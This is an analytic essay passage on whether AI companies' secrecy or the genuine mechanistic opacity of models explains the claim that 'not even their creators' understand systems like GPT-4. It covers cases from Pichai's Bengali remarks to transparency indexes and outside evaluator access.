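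Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, attributed the company's secrecy mainly to "a competitive environment" and expected safety to become an important reason as models grew more capable, according to Kahn (2023) in Fortune's *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says...*. He took the same view in a talk that Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI [Entire Talk]* (2023) dates to 26 April. In a transcript from STVP (2024), Stanford's entrepreneurship programme, he acknowledges that secrecy is for now "in the competitive phase", because the models are not yet capable enough for safety to be the deciding factor.

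Sutskever's longer-term argument was that the technology itself is dangerous. Boucher, a blogger, quotes his answer to The Verge, which had asked why OpenAI changed its policy on sharing research: "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." Sutskever said that if AI will one day be "extremely, unbelievably potent", it makes no sense to let everyone have it. Boucher replied that this is also a strong argument against letting a for-profit company control it.

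The argument for secrecy is reasonable, since instructions for building a dangerous system are dangerous too, but it supports withholding some facts much more than others. A rival could use the training method to build a similar model. It is harder to see how anyone could do much harm with GPT-4's carbon footprint, which Kahn lists among the things OpenAI would not reveal.

Many researchers were unimpressed, and Vice's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy* collected reactions in the week of the release. Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, found it hard to rely on results that she could not "verify or replicate". Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University thought it misleading to call the document a technical report when it had no technical details. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech rejected Sutskever's defence, arguing that anyone with enough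 resources could do what OpenAI had done and that the company was protecting its place in the market. Bender was not surprised and accused OpenAI of "willfully ignoring the most basic risk mitigation strategies".

Schmidt posted a more specific objection on the day of the release. He argued that training data shapes what a model produces, including its biases, and that people need to know about those biases to decide where not to use it. OpenAI's choices, he wrote, "make this impossible". He also suspected that the company had an unstated reason for withholding the data, which was to avoid lawsuits. Artists were suing Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, whose makers had trained it on LAION-5B, a public collection that people could search for their own pictures. Authors who wanted to sue OpenAI had no comparable collection to search.

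Schmidt was right that the data matters, although "impossible" is too strong. Outsiders can look for bias by asking GPT-4 the same question many times, changing only, say, a person's name or nationality. Such tests can detect a bias but don't show where it came from, and they cover only situations the testers have thought of. A list of the data's sources would have suggested what else to test. Schmidt's suspicion about lawsuits is plausible but unproven. If he was right, fear of lawsuits would also discourage a company from examining its data too closely, because a court might ask what it had found.

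He also wrote that neural networks are "notoriously black boxes", and that OpenAI was setting a standard that would "extend that mystery farther". This was a fair description from his position, since secrecy and mechanistic opacity both left him unable to say why GPT-4 behaved as it did. But the mechanistic opacity would have remained even if OpenAI had ended the secrecy, which it could have done quickly.

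An exchange in Kahn's article shows how hard it can be to distinguish what a company withholds from what it doesn't know. GPT-4 made up facts less often than its predecessor, and Kahn asked how OpenAI had achieved this. "We just teach it not to hallucinate," Sutskever said. Two of his colleagues gave more detail. Ryan Lowe said the company had spent about six months on further training, added more examples of accurate answers, and used GPT-4 itself to write practice conversations. Jakub Pachocki said that the model's larger size and the additional data seemed to be part of the reason. Lowe was releasing information that OpenAI could have withheld. Pachocki's "seemed" may reflect a gap in the company's own knowledge, since it could observe that a larger model trained on more data made fewer mistakes without knowing what had changed inside it.

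### Secrecy and explanation in four cases

If secrecy and mechanistic opacity are really different, there should be cases of each without the other. There are.

| | Somebody can explain how it works | Nobody can fully explain how it works |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosed** | A published decision tree | GPT-2, LLaMA |
| **Withheld** | A secret but simple scoring formula | GPT-4 |

A small decision tree is a short series of questions, such as whether an applicant for a parking permit lives in the town and, if so, whether the car is registered at the same address. If the town publishes the tree, anyone who is refused a permit can see why.

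Suppose a lender gives each applicant 50 points, adds 10 for every year in the same job, subtracts 25 for every missed payment and refuses anyone who scores below 40. It keeps the formula secret. An applicant with two years in the job and two missed payments scores 20 and is refused without knowing why. Any clerk at the lender could explain the refusal in a sentence. It would be clearly wrong to say that not even the creators understand this system, even though customers can't see how it works.

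If the lender tells applicants their scores, it may not be able to keep its formula secret for long. Someone who guesses the formula's general form can work out its three numbers from three test applications. An applicant with no years in the job and no missed payments scores 50, one with a year in the job and no missed payments scores 60, and one with no years in the job and one missed payment scores 25. This approach does not work on GPT-4. People have sent it a vast number of prompts and learned a lot about its behaviour, but they have not worked out its method from its answers.

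GPT-2 and LLaMA are the most important cases for the letter's claim because their developers released the kind of information that OpenAI withheld about GPT-4. OpenAI published GPT-2's weights in 2019. Meta released LLaMA to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone leaked the weights publicly within about a week. Meta had also published the sources of LLaMA's training text and the share from each. About two thirds came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. So when the letter appeared, a determined outsider could obtain a capable language model, its exact design and a fairly good description of its data.

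None of this fully explained even GPT-2, as OpenAI's study of the model's neurons confirmed later that spring. Publishing a model's details does not reveal how its internal mechanisms work, so the letter's claim about understanding would have been no more or less accurate if OpenAI had published everything about GPT-4 at its release.

However, secrecy limits who can work on reducing mechanistic opacity, even though it does not cause that opacity. Outsiders could trace a circuit in GPT-2 small only because its weights were public. If many more people had been able to study GPT-4, they would probably have explained more of it by now.

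Both divisions in the table are also matters of degree. Researchers have explained parts of GPT-2, for instance. "Open" usually means that the weights are public, so the training data of an open model such as GPT-2 can still be secret, unexamined or both.

### Two admissions in the "Sparks" paper

By early 2023, fourteen researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, had been able to test an early version of GPT-4 that the public did not yet know about. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), which the letter also cites, Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues described what the model could do and admitted that they were ignorant about it in two different ways.

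Bubeck and colleagues wrote of GPT-4 that "we do not have access to the full details of its vast training data". This affected their whole method, because researchers normally measure a model with standard tests, and GPT-4 might have been trained on those tests or similar ones. A high score could have reflected either ability or memorized answers. They therefore invented tasks that they thought nobody had written down before. In the best-known one, they asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language that scientists use to make diagrams from typed commands.

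GPT-4's training data might still have included a TikZ drawing of a unicorn. So the researchers took the code GPT-4 had written, removed the part that drew the horn, altered the rest and asked the model to put the horn back. GPT-4 put the horn in the right place, which is decent evidence that it could identify the head from the code and was not just repeating a memorised drawing. OpenAI could have made the question easier to settle by searching the training data for TikZ unicorns.

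Near the end, Bubeck and colleagues also admitted that their study was "entirely phenomenological", meaning that it described what GPT-4 does without explaining it. They did "not address the fundamental questions of why and how it achieves such remarkable intelligence", and they called working out the mechanisms a formidable challenge. Strictly speaking, they said only that they had left the subject out. But they went on to ask how a combination of simple parts could reason, plan and create, and they did not suggest that anyone at OpenAI had the answer.

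A full list of the training data would have resolved much of the first difficulty but hardly any of the second. Part of the first might have remained too, because OpenAI did not always know what was in its own data, as the BIG-bench episode shows, and a search for exact passages cannot rule out that the model had seen something similar to a new task.

### What disclosure and outside access reach today

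Since 2023, researchers and governments have worked hard to reduce corporate secrecy about AI models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team from Stanford and other universities began in October 2023, scores companies out of 100, with one point for each kind of information they publish. According to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the best companies in the first edition scored only between 47 and 54. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) gives the figures for all three editions.

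| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The averages are not strictly comparable from year to year, although they appear to rise and then collapse. In 2024 the team asked companies to submit reports, and many used them to disclose facts that had not been public. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team changed its criteria for 2025 and made several of them harder to meet. The scores also depend on effort, because companies that prepared their own reports did considerably better.

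Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, disclosed how much computation it had used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points and Meta's by 29. Training data and computation, which OpenAI withheld for GPT-4, are still among the subjects companies disclose least about. Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with the tests it reports. Outsiders therefore often cannot check whether a model saw a test's material in training, just as the Microsoft researchers could not with their unicorn.

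A company that releases its models' weights may still disclose little else. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open models, averaged 30 on the index, well below the average for all companies. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. But the index measures what a company discloses, and nobody, including IBM, has an explanation of how its models work.

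Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that put a new general-purpose model on the European market to publish a summary of the content they used to train it. Companies have until August 2027 to do the same for older models. In the official template, companies list the main datasets, the approximate amount of each type of material, and the largest web domains from which they collected text. Big companies list the top tenth of domains, ranked by how much they collected from each.

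This would have answered some of Schmidt's questions about GPT-4. It also slightly reduces the problem of unexamined data, because a company has to look at its data at least closely enough to rank the domains. But a domain name reveals little about individual pages. A novelist who sees a large book-sharing site on the list cannot be sure that the company used her novel, and a summary of this kind would not have exposed a few stray files from BIG-bench.

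Companies have begun to show selected outsiders some facts that are too sensitive to publish. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started to give a team from METR access similar to that of its own employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people from METR have desks and equipment at the company. Anthropic says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what "the company itself understands".

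That phrase limits what the arrangement can achieve. Even if it succeeds completely, METR will understand Anthropic's models only as well as Anthropic does, though it might do somewhat better if its staff notice things in the data or test results that the company has overlooked. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told reporters that access needs to come with expertise and tests that others can repeat.

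METR published a first result, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. It is about how much AI speeds up the company's research, not what happens inside a model, but it shows how far the access extends. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". OpenAI gave essentially the same competitive reason in 2023, but now six outsiders have seen what Anthropic is withholding and can tell the public that it exists.

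METR writes that much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about what to make of it.

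## What company leaders said and what the press made of it

Most people learned about the limits of researchers' understanding from television or headlines rather than technical reports, usually alongside a quotation from someone whose company built the models. In 2023 the people quoted tended to speak more carefully than the Future of Life Institute had in its letter. Reporters often included the caveats, and the most serious error in the coverage was about a model's training data.

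### Pichai's black box

Probably the best-known admission came from Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, in a *60 Minutes* episode that CBS broadcast on 16 April 2023, shortly after Google released Bard, its rival to ChatGPT. According to the transcript in CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, Pichai said that everyone in the field calls "an aspect" of the technology a black box. "You know, you don't fully understand," he said, and "you can't quite tell why it said this" or why it made a mistake. He added that researchers "have some ideas" and that their ability to understand the systems "gets better over time".

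Pichai's statement is much milder than "no one – not even their creators – can understand". He was describing one aspect of the technology, qualified his claim with "fully" and "quite", and mentioned progress. The words "why it said this" make it fairly clear that he meant the technology's inner workings were hard to understand, not that they were being kept secret.

The reports I compare here all kept the word "fully".

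Fox News ran Koberg (2023) under the headline *Google CEO admits he, experts 'don't fully understand' how AI works*, and also reported that experts have "some ideas". The same story appeared under another title, *Google CEO admits people ‘don’t fully understand’ how artificial intelligence works*. That version slightly misquotes Pichai as saying "You don't fully tell why it said this", which runs two of his sentences together.

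Quartz kept "some ideas" but replaced the remark about progress with a statement that Google needs more research. HotHardware's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Issues Dire Warning Over Rapid Rise Of AI* quoted Pichai on what he could not explain but stopped just before "We have some ideas", leaving out what he thought researchers could explain. The Blaze's headline, *Google CEO admits he doesn't 'fully understand' how his AI works*, is accurate on this point, but the page's web address, which may preserve an earlier draft of the headline, has him admitting that he doesn't know how his own AI works.

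### The comparison with the human mind

Scott Pelley, the correspondent, asked Pichai how Google could have "turned it loose on society" without fully understanding it. Pichai replied, "I don't think we fully understand how a human mind works either."

Emily Bender called this a "rhetorical sleight of hand" in a post quoted in AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots*. She wrote that Pelley had asked why a company would release a system it does not understand, and that companies do not release human beings into society. She thought the comparison with humans encouraged viewers to see Bard as something like a person whose behaviour they must put up with. In her view, Google was either avoiding responsibility for its product or exaggerating how independent and capable it was.

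Bender was right that Pichai had not answered the question. Pichai was defending a decision to release a chatbot, which gaps in neuroscience do not justify. Hinton also compared networks with brains that October, but he was describing how much researchers knew.

A better argument, close to Pichai's, is that patients trust surgeons without any theory of how a surgeon's mind works, so complete understanding can't be a condition of trust. But that trust depends on examinations, supervised practice and long experience of other people, and there is much less evidence of this kind for a new chatbot. Earlier in the programme, Pichai had told CBS that Google was holding back more advanced versions of Bard for further testing.

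### Whether a Google model taught itself Bengali

Just before the black-box remark, the narrator introduced "emergent properties", skills that AI systems unexpectedly teach themselves. The example was a Google program that adapted on its own to the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know". James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, then said that after very little prompting in Bengali, the program "can now translate all of Bengali".

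Nobody from Google makes the first of these claims in the broadcast, though people have often attributed it to the company. Rev's *Google's Developers on the Future of AI on 60 Minutes Transcript* labels the line as the narrator's. But Manyika's remark came straight after it and sounded like confirmation.

Other outlets then attributed the claim to people who had not made it in the interview. Quartz reported that Manyika said the system wasn't trained to know Bengali. Joshua Young wrote in The Post Millennial that Pichai said Bard learned to translate Bengali without a programmer teaching it.

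*60 Minutes* claimed that Bard spoke a language "it was never trained to know". The next day, Margaret Mitchell, a Hugging Face researcher who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, looked into the claim and wrote that it "appears to be a lie" (Mitchell, 2023). She argued that prompting a model in Bengali works because the model has already learned from Bengali text.

CBS did not name the program, but BuzzFeed News identified it as PaLM, the technology behind Bard. This is almost certainly right, because Pichai had shown PaLM answering questions in Bengali at Google's developer conference the year before, and Google's spokesperson discussed PaLM when BuzzFeed News asked about the broadcast.

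Google's paper on PaLM gives Bengali's share of the training data as 0.026 percent, according to BuzzFeed News. The total was 780 billion tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes, as reported by Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*. If the percentage counts tokens, the amount of Bengali was:

780,000,000,000 × 0.00026 ≈ 203,000,000 tokens

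That is only about one token in 3,800, but if the average Bengali word takes three tokens, which is a guess, it comes to nearly 70 million words. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about a year and a half to finish.

The suggestion that PaLM had not been trained on Bengali was false, and the evidence was already public. When Google announced the model, Narang and Chowdhery (2022) wrote in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* that 22 percent of the training text was not in English and that the paper included a datasheet describing the data. Analytics India Magazine's *Did Google Bard Really Learn Bengali On its Own?* confirmed that the datasheet lists Bengali.

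### Google's defence and the translations in the data

Jason Post, the Google spokesperson, told BuzzFeed News that the company had never claimed PaLM had no training in Bengali. He said Google had trained the model to complete sentences in many languages, but not to translate or answer questions, and that it "learned these emergent capabilities on its own".

The first part of this defence holds up. In his keynote, Pichai (2022) demonstrated PaLM by asking it, in Bengali, for the national song of Bangladesh. He called the correct answer "not that surprising" because one would expect such content to exist in Bengali, so he was evidently not pretending that the model had been trained without any Bengali.

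Much of the confusion comes from the phrase "trained to know". It can mean that the training data included Bengali, which it did, or that someone set out to teach the model Bengali, which apparently nobody did. In the second sense, Google did not train PaLM to know English either, since the model learned both languages by predicting the next token. The example seems mysterious only if viewers take the phrase in the first sense and assume the data contained no Bengali.

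Pichai had made a different mistake in the keynote, when he said that PaLM "has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English", meaning sentences that appear in both languages. Briakou and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, checked the data and published their results in May 2023, a month after the broadcast.

The researchers used one program to label the language of each token and pick out passages that mixed English with another language. A second program represented the meaning of each sentence as a list of numbers and matched sentences across the two languages. If two sentences were close enough in meaning and passed some further checks, the researchers counted them as a translation pair. They found more than 30 million pairs across 44 languages, including 43,046 in Bengali and English. In two of the Bengali pairs, the text had the label "Bengali:", the format researchers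 normally use to ask a model for a translation.

The count is rough, because Briakou and colleagues expected their tools to be less accurate for languages with little text, and the method misses translations of anything shorter than a sentence. But even if nine in ten of the Bengali pairs were errors, more than 4,000 would remain, and Pichai had said there were none. Google had not deliberately added translations, and Pichai seems to have assumed that there weren't any.

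This is a clear case of unexamined data. It had been published that the data included Bengali, and Google could have found the translations into English by searching its own files. AIwire reports that Mitchell accused the company of choosing to remain ignorant of everything in its training data. The study suggests she was right that Google executives were making claims without knowing what the data contained, although some of the company's researchers were probably already looking when CBS broadcast the interview.

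### What the data did not explain

To test whether PaLM learned to translate from the translations found in its data, Briakou and colleagues trained smaller versions of the model with and without the passages that contained them, which made up about half a percent of the training examples. They then asked the models to translate into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian, with no examples in the prompt. The table shows the average scores on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a translation matches one by a human.

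| Training data | Model with 1 billion weights | Model with 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| Without passages containing translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| Without most non-English text | 1.1 | 17.3 |

The accidental translations mattered a great deal for the smaller model and much less for the larger one. Even with hardly any text in other languages, the larger model could translate a bit. Nobody repeated the experiment with the full PaLM, which has 540 billion weights, but the trend somewhat supports Google's view that a large model can learn to translate without many direct examples.

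The results do not support the idea that a model could learn Bengali without any Bengali text in its training data. The larger model trained on almost no foreign text could translate only from languages that use the Latin alphabet, and Bengali has its own script. The filters had also missed some foreign text. These results are consistent with Mitchell's statement on Twitter, reported by BuzzFeed News, that an AI system cannot speak a language well if it has never had access to it.

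Bender also objected to Manyika's claim that the model could translate "all of Bengali", asking what that meant and how anyone had tested it. Briakou and colleagues partly answer her questions with tests on 1,012 Wikipedia sentences. With five examples in the prompt, PaLM scored 35.4 when translating from Bengali into English, compared with 47.2 from French. When asked to translate into Bengali using the standard prompt without examples, PaLM produced Bengali only about two thirds of the time. With five examples, it always did. Manyika was right that a little prompting made a big difference, but "all of Bengali" was an exaggeration.

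None of this explains how PaLM's weights turn a Bengali sentence into an English one. That was a gap in Google's understanding, and Pichai's remark about a black box described it fairly well. But CBS illustrated it with a supposed mystery that the datasheet mostly explains.

Mitchell thought that a belief in "magic" properties served Google's public relations. That may be true, but if Google had wanted to hide the Bengali in its training data, it probably would not have published the percentage. Bender's concern about the effect of such talk is more convincing. She told BuzzFeed News that talk of mysterious emergent properties makes it harder to write suitable regulation, and she wanted people to hold companies responsible instead of the systems they sell. A regulator who believes that a model learned a language without being trained on it has no reason to ask what text the company used.

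### Clark and Guterres at the Security Council

The United Nations Security Council held its first debate on AI on 18 July 2023. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, told the Council that even AI's "own designers have no idea where their stunning technological breakthrough may lead". The same wording appears in the official record, United Nations Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), and in Guterres (2023), *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*.

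Guterres was talking about AI's consequences, though his sentence sounds very like the letter's "not even their creators". He had just described how fast ChatGPT spread and how much money people expected AI to generate, and he went on to discuss its effects on development, human rights and peace. He also compared AI with the printing press. The first printers knew exactly how a press worked but could not have foreseen its effects on Europe. Researchers might similarly be unable to foresee AI's effects even if they could explain every output.

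Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke next and did address how the systems work. In his prepared remarks, which appear in *AI Safety and Corporate Power*, he wrote that "in a fundamental sense, we do not fully understand these systems", and compared the situation to building engines without understanding the science of combustion. In the official record, Clark tells the Council that "we do not understand its systems", without the word "fully".

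Clark noted that his speech differed from the text by about 20 words, with no real change in substance. He may have dropped "fully" as he spoke, or the editors of the United Nations record may have left it out. The sentence in the record includes the odd phrase "a fundamental sense surrounding AI is that", which suggests that someone reworked it. Either way, anyone who quotes the record will attribute a blunter claim to Clark than the one he wrote.

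Clark's comparison with engines is less alarming than it may sound, because people did build engines before they understood combustion. Thomas Newcomen's coal-fired steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than sixty years before Antoine Lavoisier explained burning as a reaction with oxygen. Engineers can make a machine useful through trial and error, but it is harder for them to predict when it will fail. Clark went on to make this point, saying that people find uses for AI systems that the developers did not anticipate, and that a system may show subtle problems only after its release.

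Clark proposed better testing as a remedy, and he too compared AI with people. He said that people in critical jobs such as the emergency services go through rigorous evaluation, and asked why AI should not. Clark used the comparison much better than Pichai did, because it leads to a demand on the companies instead of an excuse for them. He admitted that no standards yet existed for testing the most advanced systems for misuse or safety.

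### Blunt and careful versions from the same people

Sometimes researchers, rather than reporters, left out the qualifications. "Language models can explain neurons in language models", a May 2023 OpenAI paper that used GPT-4 to label neurons, said of language models in its opening that "we do not understand how they work". OpenAI's blog post announcing the study said instead that "our understanding of how they work internally is still very limited".

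The blog post is more accurate than the paper. "Very limited" allows for the thousand or so neurons that the researchers had described fairly well, and "internally" excludes the design and training procedure, which OpenAI understood. The paper may overstate the problem because researchers often begin with the problem they want to solve and have some reason to make it sound as large as possible. A journalist could have quoted either sentence accurately, but the two would have left readers with rather different impressions.

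Samuel Bowman worded the point differently for different audiences. In his survey that April, he wrote that experts were not *yet* able to interpret the inner workings of language models. In June, on the What's Your Problem podcast episode *The Mystery at the Heart of ChatGPT* (2023), he said that "in a literal sense" researchers do know what happens inside a model. They can say that a certain word makes one number bigger, which makes another smaller, and so on. Someone could keep this up for twenty years, he said, and would then have explained what happened, but researchers had not found any other way of describing the models that made it clear why they behave as they do or when they are reliable.

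Bowman also told listeners that researchers had found that a model's internal activity can contain a sort of map when it reads a story about people walking around a house. One part of the map records that Susan is in the living room, and another that the living room connects to the bedroom. If researchers reverse the number that places Susan in the living room, the model continues the story as if she were somewhere else. This is good evidence that the model uses the map, although Bowman warned that such maps become a mess when the story is hard to follow.

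Later in the conversation, he put it more simply, saying "We don't understand how they work." The podcast's description of the episode makes a different claim, that "nobody really understands what they can do", including the people who build them. This claim is about abilities and concerns prediction more than explanation, though Bowman had discussed both.

In July, Noam Hassenfeld interviewed Bowman for Vox. The headline, "Even the scientists who build AI can't tell you how it works" (Hassenfeld 2023), omits the "yet" from Bowman's survey. Below it is the quotation "We built it, we trained it, but we don't know what it's doing." Hassenfeld writes that AI researchers shrug when someone asks how ChatGPT can write essays or pass the bar exam. He then quotes Bowman as saying that anyone who looks inside such a system will "just see millions of numbers flipping around".

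The headline is defensible, because a reader who wants to know how ChatGPT passed the bar exam would not get a satisfactory answer. But "they shrug" is unfair to researchers such as Bowman, who could describe the training, the arithmetic and a few things that models represent. The headline is also broad enough to suggest that the scientists could not explain any of this. Bowman was partly responsible for that impression, since he had used similarly broad language.

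### Altman, Hassabis and Amodei

The heads of the three best-known AI laboratories contributed less to this coverage than one might expect. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, appeared in the same *60 Minutes* programme as Pichai but made no similar admission. When Pelley asked how the chess program AlphaZero achieves creativity, Hassabis answered that it plays against itself tens of millions of times and so explores parts of chess that people may not have considered. His answer explains how the program became strong, but not how the trained network judges a particular position.

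*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, collects statements of this kind. It dates Sam Altman's acknowledgement that the field lacks understanding to 2024, and those of Hassabis and Dario Amodei to 2025. The website accompanies a book that warns of extinction from AI, so its writers had good reason to look for earlier examples, though they may have missed some.

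The same page describes an error in the opposite direction, one further from the truth than the Vox headline. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had told policymakers, in effect, that researchers had solved the black-box problem. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, repeated this to the US Senate and later acknowledged, when pressed, that it was not true. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, and the programmer John Carmack were among the signers of the firm's statement. Carmack explained that he "hadn't proofread" it.

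The press was still repeating the 2023 claim two years later, in wording that still varied. In April 2025, Quanta Magazine wrote of the researchers who build language models that understanding is "about the one thing they haven't achieved". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), published that June, called it an "indisputable truth" that AI companies "don't know exactly why or how" their models work. Its next paragraph dropped "exactly" and said the companies "don't know why their machines do what they do". Axios added that no AI company disputes this. No company could dispute the version with "exactly", but Anthropic had grounds to dispute the one without it, because it had already traced how one of its models reached some of its answers.

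## How the claim was read as a complaint about secrecy

When reporters shortened statements about the limits of understanding, they usually dropped a qualifier but still wrote about how the models work. A few writers instead took "nobody understands these systems" to mean that companies won't let anybody look inside. One trade publication attributed a view of this kind to Emily Bender, who had written something more careful.

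### What Bender wrote and what Computing reported

Bender went through the Future of Life Institute's letter passage by passage in a thread of posts. At the sentence about creators, she asked whether people could "understand" the systems, putting the word in quotation marks. She granted that there are "plenty of open questions" about how deep neural networks turn inputs into outputs, but said researchers would be much better able to study the systems if the laboratories were open about how they made them.

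Computing, a British publication for IT professionals, covered Bender's criticisms in *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash*. The article's paragraph about understanding does not name her, but the paragraphs before and after it do, so most readers would take it as a summary of her views.

| | Bender's thread | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| How the models work inside | "plenty of open questions" | They "are not black boxes" |
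| What disclosure would do | Put researchers in a better position to study them | They "could be understood" |
| What companies should disclose | Training data, architecture and training regimes | Training data and architecture |
| How companies could control the models | Not make them so easily available | Limit their data sources and add guardrails before launch |

The most serious loss is Bender's concession, in the first row, that much about the models is unexplained. Computing instead told its readers that there is no black box, which Bender did not write. She reproduced the letter's passage about "black-box models" and commented only on the race to make them larger and on the idea that AI is too powerful. Later in the thread she wrote that "accurate, transparent and interpretable" made sense as goals. Listing both transparency and interpretability suggests that she did not think disclosure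 was enough for understanding, though a quick remark on a list of adjectives is weak evidence.

Computing also treated better conditions for research as success, though someone who is better placed to study a thing may still fail to understand it. The last row differs so much from the thread that the reporter may have mixed in another critic's opinion.

Bender's remark was accurate, but it doesn't quite answer the letter. Disclosure would help people outside the laboratories, but the letter said that even the people inside did not understand the systems. A hurried reporter could easily have taken her reply as a denial of that claim.

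Other journalists who covered Bender's objections that week did not make this mistake. Meyer's Fortune article *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023) summarised her complaint as one about hype and the concentration of power. Bender brought up transparency in a Marketplace radio interview, *Do we have an AI hype problem?* (McCarty Carino, 2023), but she meant labels identifying machine-generated text.

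### The argument step by step

Computing did not spell out an argument. The view it reported seems to rest on something like this:

1. AI companies withhold their models' training data and design.
2. Outside researchers need this information to study the models properly.
3. So the withholding explains why nobody understands the models.
4. So people would understand the models if the companies disclosed the information.

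Steps 1 and 2 were largely true of GPT-4, but they concern only outsiders, so step 3, which is about everybody, does not follow from them. The letter's sentence is about the creators, who would understand the models if secrecy were the reason for the ignorance. Yet OpenAI's own researchers, who could look up anything the company had withheld, described their understanding of how language models work internally as very limited.

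Step 4 also requires the information to be sufficient for understanding a model, but step 2 is only the claim that researchers need it. It isn't sufficient, because researchers still don't fully understand models with public weights, such as GPT-2.

The history of Linear B, a script from Bronze Age Greece, shows that the two kinds of ignorance can coexist. Arthur Evans began digging up clay tablets at Knossos in 1900 and published only a fraction of them before he died in 1941. Other scholars had good reason to complain, since they could not study the unpublished texts. But Evans could not read the tablets either. Saying "not even Evans can read them" would have been true, and it would not have been a complaint about how little he published. Scholars later published many more tablets, which helped a great deal, but the script remained unread until Michael Ventris deciphered it soon afterward,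 in 1952.

A more modest version of the argument is sound, and it is probably close to what Bender meant. Disclosure would let more people study the models, and their findings could eventually help the creators understand the models better too.

Joshua Kroll had made a stronger case in 2018, in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, without resting it on disclosure alone. He argues that algorithms are "fundamentally understandable pieces of technology" because people build and operate software for a purpose and make choices along the way. He blames opacity on power more than on complexity. His argument is persuasive if understanding a system means knowing what it is for, what its makers chose and what results it produces. A regulator may often need no more than that. But knowing these things does not explain why GPT-4 gave one answer rather than another, and that is the kind of understanding Russell,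 Hinton and Bowman said was missing.

### Why "black box" suggests secrecy

The letter's wording probably encouraged the confusion, because "black box" had often meant something hidden. Scientific American's *Why We Need to See Inside AI's Black Box* explains that developers put a model "in a black box" to protect their intellectual property, and may do the same with the training data. It calls a system with public algorithms, data and model a "glass box". A reader who stopped there would learn only the secrecy meaning. The next paragraph adds that researchers sometimes describe aspects of glass boxes as black boxes too, because they don't fully understand how deep learning works.

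The artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio traces this meaning to earlier campaigns over automated decisions. In *The Black Box Myth* (2025), he recalls that activists wanted to know, for example, what banks were using to automate loan decisions, and writes that their complaint "was never about the internal maths of neural networks". "Never" is too strong, because Jenna Burrell had made the internal maths one of her three forms of opacity in 2016. But people who had followed those campaigns could easily have heard "black-box models" as an accusation that someone was hiding something.

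Salvaggio himself writes that "interpretability is not transparency", and he lists things a company could publish without any progress in interpretability, including the data and the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the company gives a chatbot before the user's first message. His example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, which had hidden instructions to challenge "mainstream narratives if necessary". Reading that line could have explained a good part of why Grok sounded so contrarian, but not how the network turns an instruction into a style of writing.

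### What the critics of secrecy got right

Some questions about a model's answers do depend on information that only the company has. An article in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, discusses ChatGPT's answer to a question about travelling faster than light. ChatGPT correctly said this is impossible but confused scale with distance in its reasoning. That confusion is common in popular science writing, so the model may have picked it up from its training text. Nobody outside OpenAI could check, because the company had not released the text.

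The same difficulty affects correct answers. An outsider without the training data, such as the researchers who asked GPT-4 to draw unicorns, can't easily tell a new ability from recall.

Arthur Spirling, a political and data scientist at New York University, raised another problem, which ChemistryViews' *Open-Source AI Models for Scientific Advancement* summarises. A company may change a closed model or its training data at any time, and then other scientists cannot repeat an experiment that used the old version. Disclosure almost completely solves this problem, because a laboratory with the weights and settings can run the same model again next year, whether or not anyone can explain it.

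Disclosure also lets people check what a company says about its product. In *Oversight of AI*, her written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Mitchell (2024) gives this as one of several reasons for requiring disclosure. She cites Google's claim about Bengali translations as one she doubted. She suggests that companies could show sensitive material only to independent parties who agree to keep it confidential.

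Mitchell, who wrote *Stochastic Parrots* with Bender, is one of the best-known advocates of disclosure, but she does not promise that it would bring understanding. She told the senators that there is "no well-developed, mature science" of how training data affects a model's output. Researchers could use a published dataset to develop such a science, but they would still have to train models on different selections of data, starting with small models and moving to larger ones, and compare how they behave. Even then, they would mainly get better at predicting a model's behavior. A developer might learn that a certain kind of text makes a certain kind of answer more likely without learning how training on that text has this effect.

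### The charge that mystery sells

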